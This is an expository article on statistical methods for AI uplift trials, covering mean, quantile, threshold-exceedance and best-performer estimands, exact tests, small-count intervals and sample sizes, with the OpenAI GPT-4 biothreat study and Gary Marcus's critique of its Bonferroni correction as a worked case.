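# Quantile, Threshold-Exceedance and Best-Performer Measures in AI Uplift Trials

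## What an uplift trial estimates and what a difference in means leaves out

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers split participants into groups, called arms. Participants in the AI arm may use the AI system, while those in the control arm work without it, with other tools, usually the internet. The researchers score everyone's work and, in most reports, subtract the control arm's average score from the AI arm's. Companies and governments use the result when deciding how to release and safeguard an AI system. Some developers' policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory, and uplift trials are one source of evidence on whether a system has reached them.

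Most of these trials are small. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies, and discussed 16 studies. Fifteen were randomised trials with at least two arms. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and seven studies aimed at least partly to gauge how far AI could help an attacker. Paskov and colleagues call the word "uplift" a misnomer because some trials find no improvement. The control condition can also be hard to enforce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, warns that participants may open a commercial chatbot after hours.

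### Two potential scores per person

The comparison relies on the idea of potential outcomes. Before the trial starts, each participant has two possible scores, Y(1) with the AI system and Y(0) without it. Their individual gain is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two scores can be observed because each participant is in only one arm. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) describes this as what is commonly called the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Testing the same person in both conditions does not fully solve it, because they bring experience from the first attempt to the second.

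Randomisation gets round the problem for averages. If a random draw decides who goes into which arm, then talent, effort and prior knowledge can differ between the arms only by luck, and the control arm's average can stand in for what the AI arm would have scored without AI. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect, the mean of the individual gains over all N participants:

τ = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

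Nobody can compute τ directly, because one of the two scores is missing for every person in the sum. The difference between the two observed averages is an unbiased estimate of τ, meaning that its average over all possible random assignments is exactly τ.

Here τ is the estimand, the quantity the trial sets out to learn, and the difference in averages is the estimator, the formula used to estimate it from the data. ICH, the international council that harmonises the rules for drug trials, describes the estimand as "what is to be estimated" and says it should follow from the clinical question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this to AI trials and recommends that researchers fix the population, treatment, comparator and outcome before they collect data, because otherwise they can switch to a different quantity after seeing the results.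 For instance, some people in an AI arm will hardly open the tool, so the effect of offering access differs from the effect of using it. A trial of novices might also concern their average score, the share who finish the job, or how good the best of them become, and even flawless randomisation does not help if the trial estimates the wrong quantity.

### An invented trial with two versions

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose 40 people in each arm take a test, and control scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Participants who reach the cut-off score of 80 count as successes. Under *even gain*, AI access adds 2.5 points to everyone's score. Under *concentrated gain*, it adds 25 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest, and who gains is unrelated to how well they would have scored without AI. The mean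 gain is 2.5 points in both cases.

A single trial will not return exactly 2.5, because the estimate depends on who is assigned to each arm. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary across repetitions of the trial. For a difference in means, the usual formula divides each arm's variance (the square of its standard deviation) by its number of people, adds the two results, and takes the square root. Under even gain, that gives √(100/40 + 100/40), or about 2.2 points. Under concentrated gain, the uneven gains raise the standard deviation of the AI arm's scores to 12.5, which raises the standard error to about 2.5 points.

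Athey and Imbens show that the usual formula overstates the uncertainty in a claim about these 80 people alone. The exact variance subtracts a term for how much the individual gains vary, but researchers leave that term out because they never see the same person's score both with and without AI. In the invented trial, where the gains are known, subtracting it would reduce the 2.5 to 2.4. For a claim about the larger population that the participants represent, the usual formula is correct.

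A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If a trial were repeated many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. If both trials estimated an effect of exactly 2.5, the interval would run from about −1.9 to 6.9 for the even-gain trial and from about −2.5 to 7.5 for the concentrated-gain trial. Both intervals include zero, and they overlap almost completely.

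A significance test assumes that AI access changes nothing and calculates how surprising the data would then be. Athey and Imbens illustrate this with a job-training experiment on 445 people, in which the 185 trainees later earned $1,790 more on average than the rest. If training had no effect on anyone, shuffling the labels "trained" and "untrained" would change nobody's earnings. Over many shuffles, a gap at least that large in either direction appeared only 0.44% of the time, which is the p-value. A one-sided test counts only gaps in the predicted direction, so it is easier to pass when the effect has the expected sign. That suits an evaluator who worries only about AI helping people, but it cannot show that AI hindered them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, reports one-sided tests alongside ordinary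 95% intervals. A result can pass a one-sided test at the 5% level even when its 95% interval includes zero.

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. At the one-sided 5% level, the invented trial has power of about 30% under even gain and 26% under concentrated gain, so roughly seven such trials in ten would miss a real effect. The trials that did detect it would overestimate it. Under even gain, an estimate must exceed about 3.7 points to be significant, which is nearly one and a half times the true effect. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* give a similar warning, putting power below 20% for a trial with 30 people per arm and a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations. That figure fits the strict significance level of 0.005 that they recommend for new claims; at the common two-sided 5% level, power would be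 about a third.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead record in detail how people use the AI system and where in the protocol they succeed. The arithmetic above partly supports this view, since a yes-or-no result from 80 people is not very informative. But a detailed record of a few participants cannot, by itself, separate the tool's effect from chance differences between the people who did and didn't receive it, so these studies still need an estimate and a standard error.

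The cut-off of 80 lies three standard deviations above the control mean, so 0.135% of the control population would reach it. Under even gain, the whole distribution shifts up by 2.5 points and the share rises to 0.3%. Under concentrated gain, nine-tenths of people still have a 0.135% chance of reaching 80, while the remaining tenth average 75 and reach it about 31% of the time, so the overall share is 3.2%.

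| | Control arm | AI arm, even gain | AI arm, concentrated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 50 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Standard error of the difference in means | – | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Share reaching 80 | 0.135% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

Success becomes about twice as common in one version and about 24 times as common in the other, but the mean gain is the same in both. The larger standard deviation is a hint that the effect was uneven, if the report includes it and the reader knows to look.

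*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) plots four patterns of individual effects that all average 0.1: a constant effect, one that varies between 0 and 0.2, one that helps some people and harms others, and one that is zero for most people and large for a few. The last closely parallels concentrated gain, and the paper's example is a promotion that works very well on the small share of customers who notice it. The paper also explains why averages became the default. Randomisation gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect but nothing comparable for the variation between people, and estimating how an effect differs between groups can take 16 times the sample needed to estimate the effect itself. These reasons of convenience and feasibility have no bearing on which quantity a decision needs.

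Real effects can also leave the top of the distribution almost unchanged. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), AI access raised students' test scores by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is close to the quarter of a standard deviation in the invented trial and about twice the median effect in an earlier survey of 747 education trials. The gain was concentrated in the middle of the distribution, and the tails hardly moved. A prediction that assumed an even gain of 0.21 standard deviations for every student would have overestimated the number of top scores.

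### How results usually appear: novices on biology tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report a much larger effect, in the usual form. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a fixed scoring scheme. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. Participants in the AI condition could use several large language models (LLMs), including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while those in the control condition had the internet without LLMs. The 47 participants with a science or engineering background each worked under one condition, typically on a single coding task. The other ten answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between conditions from one task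 to the next in a fixed order rather than a random one. Alternating keeps differences in ability between participants from distorting the comparison.

The headline result is that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 is probably one too. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them. The share of correct answers was therefore 3.4 times as high with LLMs, and the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, were roughly four times as high. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the study, describes the assisted novices as "roughly 4x more accurate" without making this distinction.

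The average combines tasks with very different results. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, mean scores were 0.413 with LLMs and 0.104 without. On a long virology design task, they were 0.534 with LLMs and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues attribute this slight and statistically unclear advantage for the control condition to having given all participants the key scientific paper. On one coding task, nobody in either condition scored above zero.

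It is harder to tell how the scores were spread across people. A rise in the average from 5% to 17% could mean that everyone improved by that much, or that 15 people in 100 went from 5% to 85% while the other 85 stayed at 5%. The two cases have the same odds ratio but very different implications for misuse. Zhang and colleagues give means for each benchmark and show spread only in figures, including one that compares the average of the top half of performers with the overall average. Even a full table of individual scores would reveal little about what the most capable one in a hundred would do. The way the study allocated tasks implies that close to nine in ten answers came from the ten participants without a science background, and ten people are a small sample however many questions they answer.

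### Three other estimands

The exceedance probability, in the last row of the table above, is the probability that a participant in a given arm reaches the success cut-off. The estimand is the difference in that probability between the arms. This measure fits tasks where a near miss is worth nothing, such as a laboratory procedure that either yields a working product or does not. The result can depend heavily on the choice of cut-off, though, and successes may be so rare that the trial needs tests designed for small counts.

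A quantile treatment effect is the difference between the arms' scores at the same quantile. At the 90th percentile, for example, it is the score that 90% of the AI arm falls below minus the score that 90% of the control arm falls below. Under even gain, the difference is 2.5 points at every quantile. Under concentrated gain, it is below 2.5 points at the median and far above that near the top. Researchers must decide which part of the distribution matters, but they do not need a success cut-off. Quantile effects do not reveal individual gains, because a person at the 90th percentile with AI might have been in the middle without it.

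Best-performer statistics, such as the maximum or the mean of the top few scores, use only the highest scores in an arm. The matching estimand is the best of m, the expected highest score among m people drawn from an arm's population. It suits situations in which many people try and a single success is enough to cause harm. The value of m must reflect how many people might try, which is unrelated to how many enrolled in the trial. The choice matters because the best of 1,000 people will normally outscore the best of 40, with or without AI.

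## The probability of reaching a success cut-off

The analyst picks a success cut-off c and replaces each participant's score with a 1 if it reaches c and a 0 if it does not. The exceedance probability is p₁ = P(Y(1) ≥ c) in the AI arm and p₀ = P(Y(0) ≥ c) in the control arm, where Y(1) and Y(0) are potential scores. The share of participants in each arm who reach c estimates that arm's probability. A share is an average of ones and zeros, so the difference between the observed shares is an unbiased estimate of p₁ − p₀, just as a difference in observed mean scores is unbiased. In the invented trial, c stays at 80 points.

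### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

There are three common ways to compare the two probabilities. The risk difference is p₁ − p₀ and the risk ratio is p₁/p₀. (The word "risk" comes from medicine and here just means probability.) The odds ratio divides the odds of success in the AI arm, p₁/(1 − p₁), by the odds in the control arm, p₀/(1 − p₀). Under concentrated gain, where 3.2% of people reach the cut-off with AI and 0.135% without it, the three work out as follows:

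- Risk difference: 3.2% − 0.135% ≈ 3.1 percentage points
- Risk ratio: 3.2/0.135 ≈ 24
- Odds ratio: (0.032/0.968) / (0.00135/0.99865) ≈ 24.5

The 24-fold increase and the 3.1-point increase describe the same change, although the first sounds much larger. Among 1,000 people, AI access raises the expected number of successes from one or two to 32. The ratio divides 32 by the one or two successes expected without AI access, while the difference divides the 31 or so extra successes by all 1,000 people, nearly all of whom fail either way. Adding 3.1 points to a baseline of 50% would give a ratio of only 1.06, and a ratio of 24 on a baseline of one in a million would raise the probability of success to only 24 in a million. The expected number of additional people who could complete a task is the difference multiplied by the number who would try.

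The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio here because almost everyone fails, so 1 − p is close to 1 in both arms. The two ratios differ more when success is common. For example, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 80% gives a risk ratio of 1.6 and an odds ratio of 4.

Another problem with risk ratios is that their size can depend heavily on whether they compare success rates or failure rates. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, illustrate this with a trial of an antibiotic against a parasite. The parasite cleared in 67 of 69 treated patients and 10 of 63 untreated ones. Treated patients were about 6 times as likely to be cured, but untreated patients were 29 times as likely to remain infected. In the invented trial, the AI arm's success rate is 24 times the control arm's, while the control arm's failure rate is only 1.03 times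 the AI arm's. Swapping success for failure only reverses the sign of a risk difference and inverts an odds ratio.

### Binomial variance and relative error

Let X be 1 if a participant succeeds and 0 otherwise, with success probability p. The mean of X is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, X² always equals X, so the mean of X² is also p. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, or p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging over n people who work independently divides the variance by n, so the standard error of an observed share is

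SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

This gets smaller as p approaches zero, which looks like good news for anyone studying rare successes. But the error relative to the thing being measured gets larger:

SE/p = √[(1 − p)/(np)] ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small

The product np is the expected number of successes, so relative precision depends on how many people succeed and hardly at all on how many take part. With 40 people in an arm:

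| True success probability | Expected successes | Standard error (percentage points) | Standard error relative to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 10% | 4 | 4.7 | 47% |
| 3.2% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 87% |
| 0.135% | 0.05 | 0.6 | 430% |

A relative error of 20% requires about 25 expected successes, which means about 750 people in the AI arm under concentrated gain and about 18,500 in the control arm. The difference between the arms is easier to estimate than the ratio, because the control arm's large relative error is small in absolute terms. Even so, with 40 people per arm, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 percentage points, and the true difference is only 3.1.

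### Fisher's exact test

Tests based on the normal distribution are unreliable with counts this low, so researchers often use Fisher's exact test. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, searched a large registry of clinical trials and found Fisher's test in roughly 25% to 30% of two-sample analyses of binary or categorical outcomes. The median trial that used it had 128 participants, close to the size of a typical uplift trial.

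Suppose that three people succeed in the AI arm and nobody does in the control arm. The analyst starts by assuming that AI access makes no difference to who succeeds. In that case the same three people would have succeeded in either arm, and the only thing left to chance is where the random draw placed them. The first had a 40 in 80 chance of landing in the AI arm. Given that, the second had a chance of 39 in 79, and the third 38 in 78. The probability that all three landed there is

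(40/80) × (39/79) × (38/78) ≈ 0.12

The one-sided p-value is this probability plus the probability of any split more favourable to the AI arm. With three successes in total, no split is more favourable, so p = 0.12. In general, if s people succeed in total, the probability that exactly x of them are in the AI arm is C(40, x) × C(40, s − x) / C(80, s), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities for the observed x and every larger value.

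A fourth success in the AI arm multiplies the p-value of 0.12 by 37/77, giving 0.058, and a fifth lowers it to 0.027. So if nobody in the control arm succeeds, the AI arm needs five successes for significance at the one-sided 5% level. Under concentrated gain, the expected number is 1.3, and the chance of five or more is about 1%. The test would therefore miss a real 24-fold increase about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for the test on mean scores.

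Part of the problem is that the possible p-values come in large jumps. When all the successes are in one arm, the p-value cannot fall between 0.058 and 0.027, and with four or fewer successes in total, no split can reach significance at the 5% level. Statisticians call such a test conservative because its actual false-positive rate is below the nominal 5%. The main analysis in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the 153-person laboratory trial, used one-sided Fisher tests, and low completion rates reduced their power.

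### Barnard's test

Fisher's calculation treats the total number of successes as fixed, but the researchers fixed only the size of each arm, at 40 people. If they had run the trial again, the total might have been 2 or 7 instead of 3. In the 1940s the statistician George Barnard proposed a test that lets the total vary.

The analyst first ranks every possible result from most to least favourable to the AI arm. With 40 people per arm, there are 41 × 41 = 1,681 possible pairs of success counts. The analyst then assumes that both arms share one success probability, π, and, for a given π, adds up the binomial probabilities of the observed result and every other result that ranks at least as high. Since π is unknown, the analyst repeats the sum for every value of π between 0 and 1 and takes the largest total as the p-value.

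Fisher's test removes the unknown common success rate by using only results with the observed total number of successes, while Barnard's test uses the largest p-value over all possible rates. Barnard's test lets the total vary, so many more results are possible, which reduces the jumps between p-values and usually increases power.

How much it helps depends on how the test ranks results. Ranking them by the difference in success rates treats 4 successes against 0 as no more extreme than 24 against 20. If the chance of success is 50% in both arms, the AI arm leads by four or more about 22% of the time, so 4 against 0 has a p-value of about 0.22, far above Fisher's 0.058. Fay and Hunsberger recommend breaking ties within this ranking, but that lowers the p-value only to about 0.16.

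Fay and Hunsberger also recommend a ranking based on Fisher's mid-p value, which counts the observed split at half its probability and more extreme splits in full. This ranking works much better when successes are rare. It gives four successes against none a p-value of about 0.03, so four successes are enough for significance. That raises the power under concentrated gain from about 1% to about 4%, an improvement too small to matter in practice. An analyst can also report the mid-p value directly, which for four against none is half of 0.058, or 0.029. Doing so does not guarantee a false-positive rate of 5% or less, but Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations for 3,125 settings in which the rate typically stayed at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of settings.

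Baas and colleagues note that no single test has the highest power for every pair of success rates, and that a poorly chosen ranking can do worse than Fisher's test. They use a computer to search for the test with the highest average power over all pairs. This test gains up to 35% in power over Fisher's test at some pairs. The average gives control success rates of 1% and 60% equal weight, which is a poor match for tasks that nearly everyone fails. They also provide a version that gives more weight to the rates researchers expect.

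The choice of test can change the conclusion. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, applied several standard methods to one small table, with 1 success in 10 against 5 in 10, and got p-values from 0.049 to 0.14. Defenders of Fisher's test argue that the total number of successes carries almost no information about the difference between the arms, so the test can treat that total as fixed with little loss. Barnard later agreed. Critics reply that the test loses power in a design that never fixed the total. Choi and colleagues mostly agree with the defenders about how much information is lost, and attribute most of the problem to the jumps between possible p-values. Researchers running a trial with three or four successes should therefore name the test before they see the counts.

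### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval for a share puts the observed value into the standard error formula. If nobody succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, as though the true probability were known to be exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe this failure in tests of AI models on small sets of questions, where the mathematics is the same. Three alternatives behave better:

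| 95% interval | 0 successes in 40 | 3 successes in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 15.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 1.6% to 20.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 2.7% to 19.9% |

The Wilson interval contains every probability p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself instead of from the data. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly, and excludes a value of p only if, under that value, the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of one at least as low, is below 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually makes the interval wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all success probabilities are equally plausible and updates that assumption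 with the data.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even in much smaller samples. The main simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumed. In further simulations where this assumption was wrong, the Bayesian method's coverage still generally matched or beat that of the usual formula.

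Combining the Wilson intervals for the two arms gives an interval for the difference between them. Bowyer and colleagues describe this method as sound but harder to find in standard software. For 3 successes against 0 with 40 people per arm, the interval runs from −2.5 to 19.9 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with AI access slightly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or enabling about one person in five to succeed.

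All of these methods count people, not attempts. If 40 people each try five tasks, the arm has 200 results, but someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the next. Treating the 200 results as independent therefore makes the interval too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped results of this kind and found that the standard correction for grouping also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage throughout.

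### What zero successes can rule out

If the true success probability is p, all n people in an arm fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As p rises this becomes less and less likely, and the 95% upper limit is the value at which it reaches 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, solve for it:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 successes in 40, the limit is 7.2%. The table's 8.8% is higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, rather than 5%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by n and gives 7.5%. Drug safety researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not mean the drug cannot cause it.

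In the invented trial, the AI arm has no successes about 27% of the time under concentrated gain (0.968⁴⁰ ≈ 0.27) and 89% of the time under even gain. A result of 0 out of 40 is therefore about 3.3 times as likely under even gain, but this is only weak evidence for even gain. The upper limit of 7.2% is more than twice the 3.2% success probability under concentrated gain, so concentrated gain remains compatible with the result. A true probability of 5% would also be compatible, and would mean about 50 successes if 1,000 people tried the task.

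Whether zero successes is an informative result depends on the rate that researchers want to exclude. Carter and Woolson give the example of a chemotherapy drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Excluding lower rates takes far more people. At 95% confidence, excluding 3.2% requires 92 failures in a row, and excluding the control arm's 0.135% would require over 2,200. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that excluding 1% requires 299. Even 299 failures in a row would not show that the true rate is zero, because a rate of 0.5% would produce such a run about 22% of the time.

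### Ratios when nobody in the control arm succeeds

A risk ratio divides by the control arm's success rate, so it has no finite value when that rate is zero. In the invented trial this happens about 95% of the time. In the other 5%, at least one control participant succeeds, so the observed control rate is at least 2.5%, over 18 times its true value, and the observed ratio is far too low. With one control success, the AI arm would need 24 successes to match the true ratio of 24, which will essentially never happen in a trial of this size.

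If neither arm has any successes, the result carries no information about the ratio of the two success probabilities. Fay and Hunsberger note that this result could be very likely whether the true ratio was 100 or 1/100, as long as both probabilities were tiny. They therefore set the p-value for any hypothesis about the ratio to 1. The risk difference is still defined, and its estimate is zero.

*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios* lists several recommendations for studies with zero events, including reporting only the absolute difference, using Bayesian methods and applying a continuity correction, which adds a small number to each count. The correction produces a ratio, but its size depends largely on the number added. If one arm has 3 successes and the other has none, adding half a success to each gives a ratio of 3.5/0.5 = 7, while adding a whole success gives 4 and adding a tenth gives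 31.

Reporting a limit on the ratio without a point estimate is more defensible. The 153-person laboratory trial used Koopman intervals, which extend Wilson's method to ratios. When the control count is zero and the AI count is not, such an interval has a lower limit but no upper one, which accurately describes what the data can support.

### Bayesian estimates and the prior

Bayesian methods always produce an estimate, because they combine the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which success probabilities were plausible beforehand. The usual prior for a success probability is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like a earlier successes and b earlier failures. After S successes among n people, the estimate is

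(S + a)/(n + a + b)

*Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) describes such estimators as weighted averages of the observed share and the prior information. With many successes the data dominate. With none, the prior supplies everything in the numerator. For 0 successes in 40:

| Prior | Estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 2.4% | 7.0% |
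| Jeffreys (a = ½, b = ½) | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| One success in 100 (a = 1, b = 99) | 0.7% | 2.1% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard choices for making as few assumptions as possible, yet one estimate is twice the other. The uniform prior is also less neutral than it appears. It gives only a 5% chance that the success probability is below 5%, which is odd for a task that experts expect nearly everyone to fail. It also has the effect of adding one success to a control arm in which the expected number of successes is 0.05.

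Some conclusions depend less on the prior. With 3 successes against 0, the probability that AI access raises the success rate is about 94% under both the uniform prior and the prior worth one success in 100, but the estimated success rate in the AI arm falls from 9.5% to 2.9%. A few successes can therefore provide evidence about the direction of an effect even when the estimate of its size depends mostly on the prior.

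Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that the p-value from Fisher's test equals the probability from a Bayesian calculation with extremely conservative priors. In the invented trial, these priors amount to assuming beforehand that everyone in the control arm succeeds and everyone in the AI arm fails. With these priors, 3 successes against 0 give a 12% probability that AI access does not help, which is the same as Fisher's p-value. The uniform prior would give about 6%.

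### How many people a trial needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the standard approximation for the number of people per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per arm by the formula, or about 470 with Fisher's test. Even the lower figure means 860 participants in total, nearly eight times the median sample size of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% would take almost 1,500 per arm.

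The same formula gives about 270 people per arm for concentrated gain. This is fewer than it takes to distinguish 5% from 10%, despite the smaller difference, because the binomial variance is low when almost everyone fails. The figure is only a rough guide, since the expected number of successes in a control arm of that size is 0.4, and the formula's normal approximation is poor at such low counts. Under even gain, where the success rate rises from 0.135% to 0.3%, the trial would need about 12,800 people per arm.

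## Choosing the cut-off, and what pass or fail discards

The cut-off of 80 in the invented trial is an assumption. Researchers in a real trial have to choose one, and there is rarely an obvious choice when experts grade written answers. An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information relevant to biological weapons.

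### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked through five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat. Graders scored the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had access to GPT-4. A score of 10 meant that the answer contained every key step.

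Mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. OpenAI ran one-sided tests for each measure, task and group, and none was significant after a Bonferroni correction. This correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests. If OpenAI counted them all, each needed a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people per arm, that requires an observed difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with about half a standard deviation without the correction. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that and so made no correction.

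To judge whether the gain mattered in practice, OpenAI then counted the people who scored at least 8. On almost every task more people reached 8 with GPT-4, but Barnard's tests found no significant difference. In an appendix, OpenAI explains why it chose 8 and tests other cut-offs. In principle only a 10 indicates success, but OpenAI considered scores close to 10 worrying too. Cut-offs of 9 and 10 left almost nothing to analyse, because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation. Cut-offs of 7 and 8 gave similar results. Experts with GPT-4 reached the cut-off on more tasks in total, and this effect was moderately large but not significant.

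The cut-off that best matched success therefore had almost no data, and the cut-offs with usable data depended on a judgement about what counts as close. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know what level of access to information would be dangerous.

### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in an essay that OpenAI had analysed its data wrongly and understated the risk. He said a Bonferroni correction suits a researcher who runs many unrelated tests with no prior hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, which a single test could answer. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also describes the correction as the core of the public criticism.

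Marcus is right that a single test of total accuracy fits the question better than dozens of tests corrected for multiple comparisons. However, OpenAI does not report choosing total accuracy as its main test before seeing the results.

His other calculations are weaker. He points out that experts with GPT-4 did better at the 8/10 cut-off on all five tasks, and that five coins all land tails only 1 time in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent and are weaker evidence than five separate coin tosses would be. He also highlights one task on which 4 of 25 experts reached 8 with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it, a fourfold difference. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17 for those counts, and an interval for the difference built from Wilson limits runs from about −6 to 31 percentage points. The data are consistent with both no effect and an effect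 large enough to be worrying.

OpenAI partly shares the concern. It notes that standard statistical methods aim to limit false positives, but that in tests of dangerous capabilities a false negative, meaning a real effect that the trial misses, may be far worse. A Bonferroni correction fits poorly with that view, because it reduces false positives but increases false negatives. An evaluator who worries mainly about missing a real effect would do better to look at the upper end of the interval.

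### How much information a cut-off discards

Marcus also objects that cut-offs "throw away information". It is possible to work out how much. Suppose scores are normal and AI access shifts all of them up by a small amount δ, measured in standard deviations. With n people per arm, the strength of the evidence from mean scores, measured as the squared effect divided by its variance, is proportional to nδ². Now put a cut-off z standard deviations above the mean. The share of people who reach it rises by about φ(z)δ, where φ is the height of the normal curve, and the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. The strength of the evidence is then proportional to nδ²φ(z)²/[p(1 − p)], so the fraction of information that survives is

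φ(z)² / [p(1 − p)]

| Position of the cut-off | Share who reach it | Information kept | People needed, relative to a test of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 44% | 2.3 times |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 13% | 7.6 times |
| 3 standard deviations above | 0.135% | 1.5% | 69 times |

The first row matches a well-known rule in medical statistics that splitting a variable at its median loses as much power as discarding a third of the data (Altman and Royston, 2006, *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*). Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated the sample sizes needed to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations with 90% power. A comparison of means needs 526 people per group. A pass/fail comparison needs 827 if the cut-off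 lies midway between the two means, and 4,053 if it lies two standard deviations higher.

In the invented trial, detecting the even gain of 2.5 points with 80% power would take about 250 people per arm using mean scores, but 12,800 using pass rates at the cut-off of 80.

Clinical researchers often lose information this way. Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell surveyed 21,435 trials and found that two-thirds had a pass/fail outcome (van Zwet, 2026, *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*). Those trials were larger on average than the ones with numerical outcomes, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The people running them seem to have recruited extra participants to make up for the lost information, but not enough.

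Besides reducing power, a pass/fail cut-off exaggerates small differences in score. If the cut-off is 80, someone who scores 79 counts as a complete failure and someone who scores 80 as a complete success, although a different grader might have swapped them. Researchers who are free to choose the cut-off may also be tempted to pick the one with the smallest p-value. Altman and Royston warn that this exaggerates the effect, makes the confidence interval too narrow and carries a high risk of a spurious finding.

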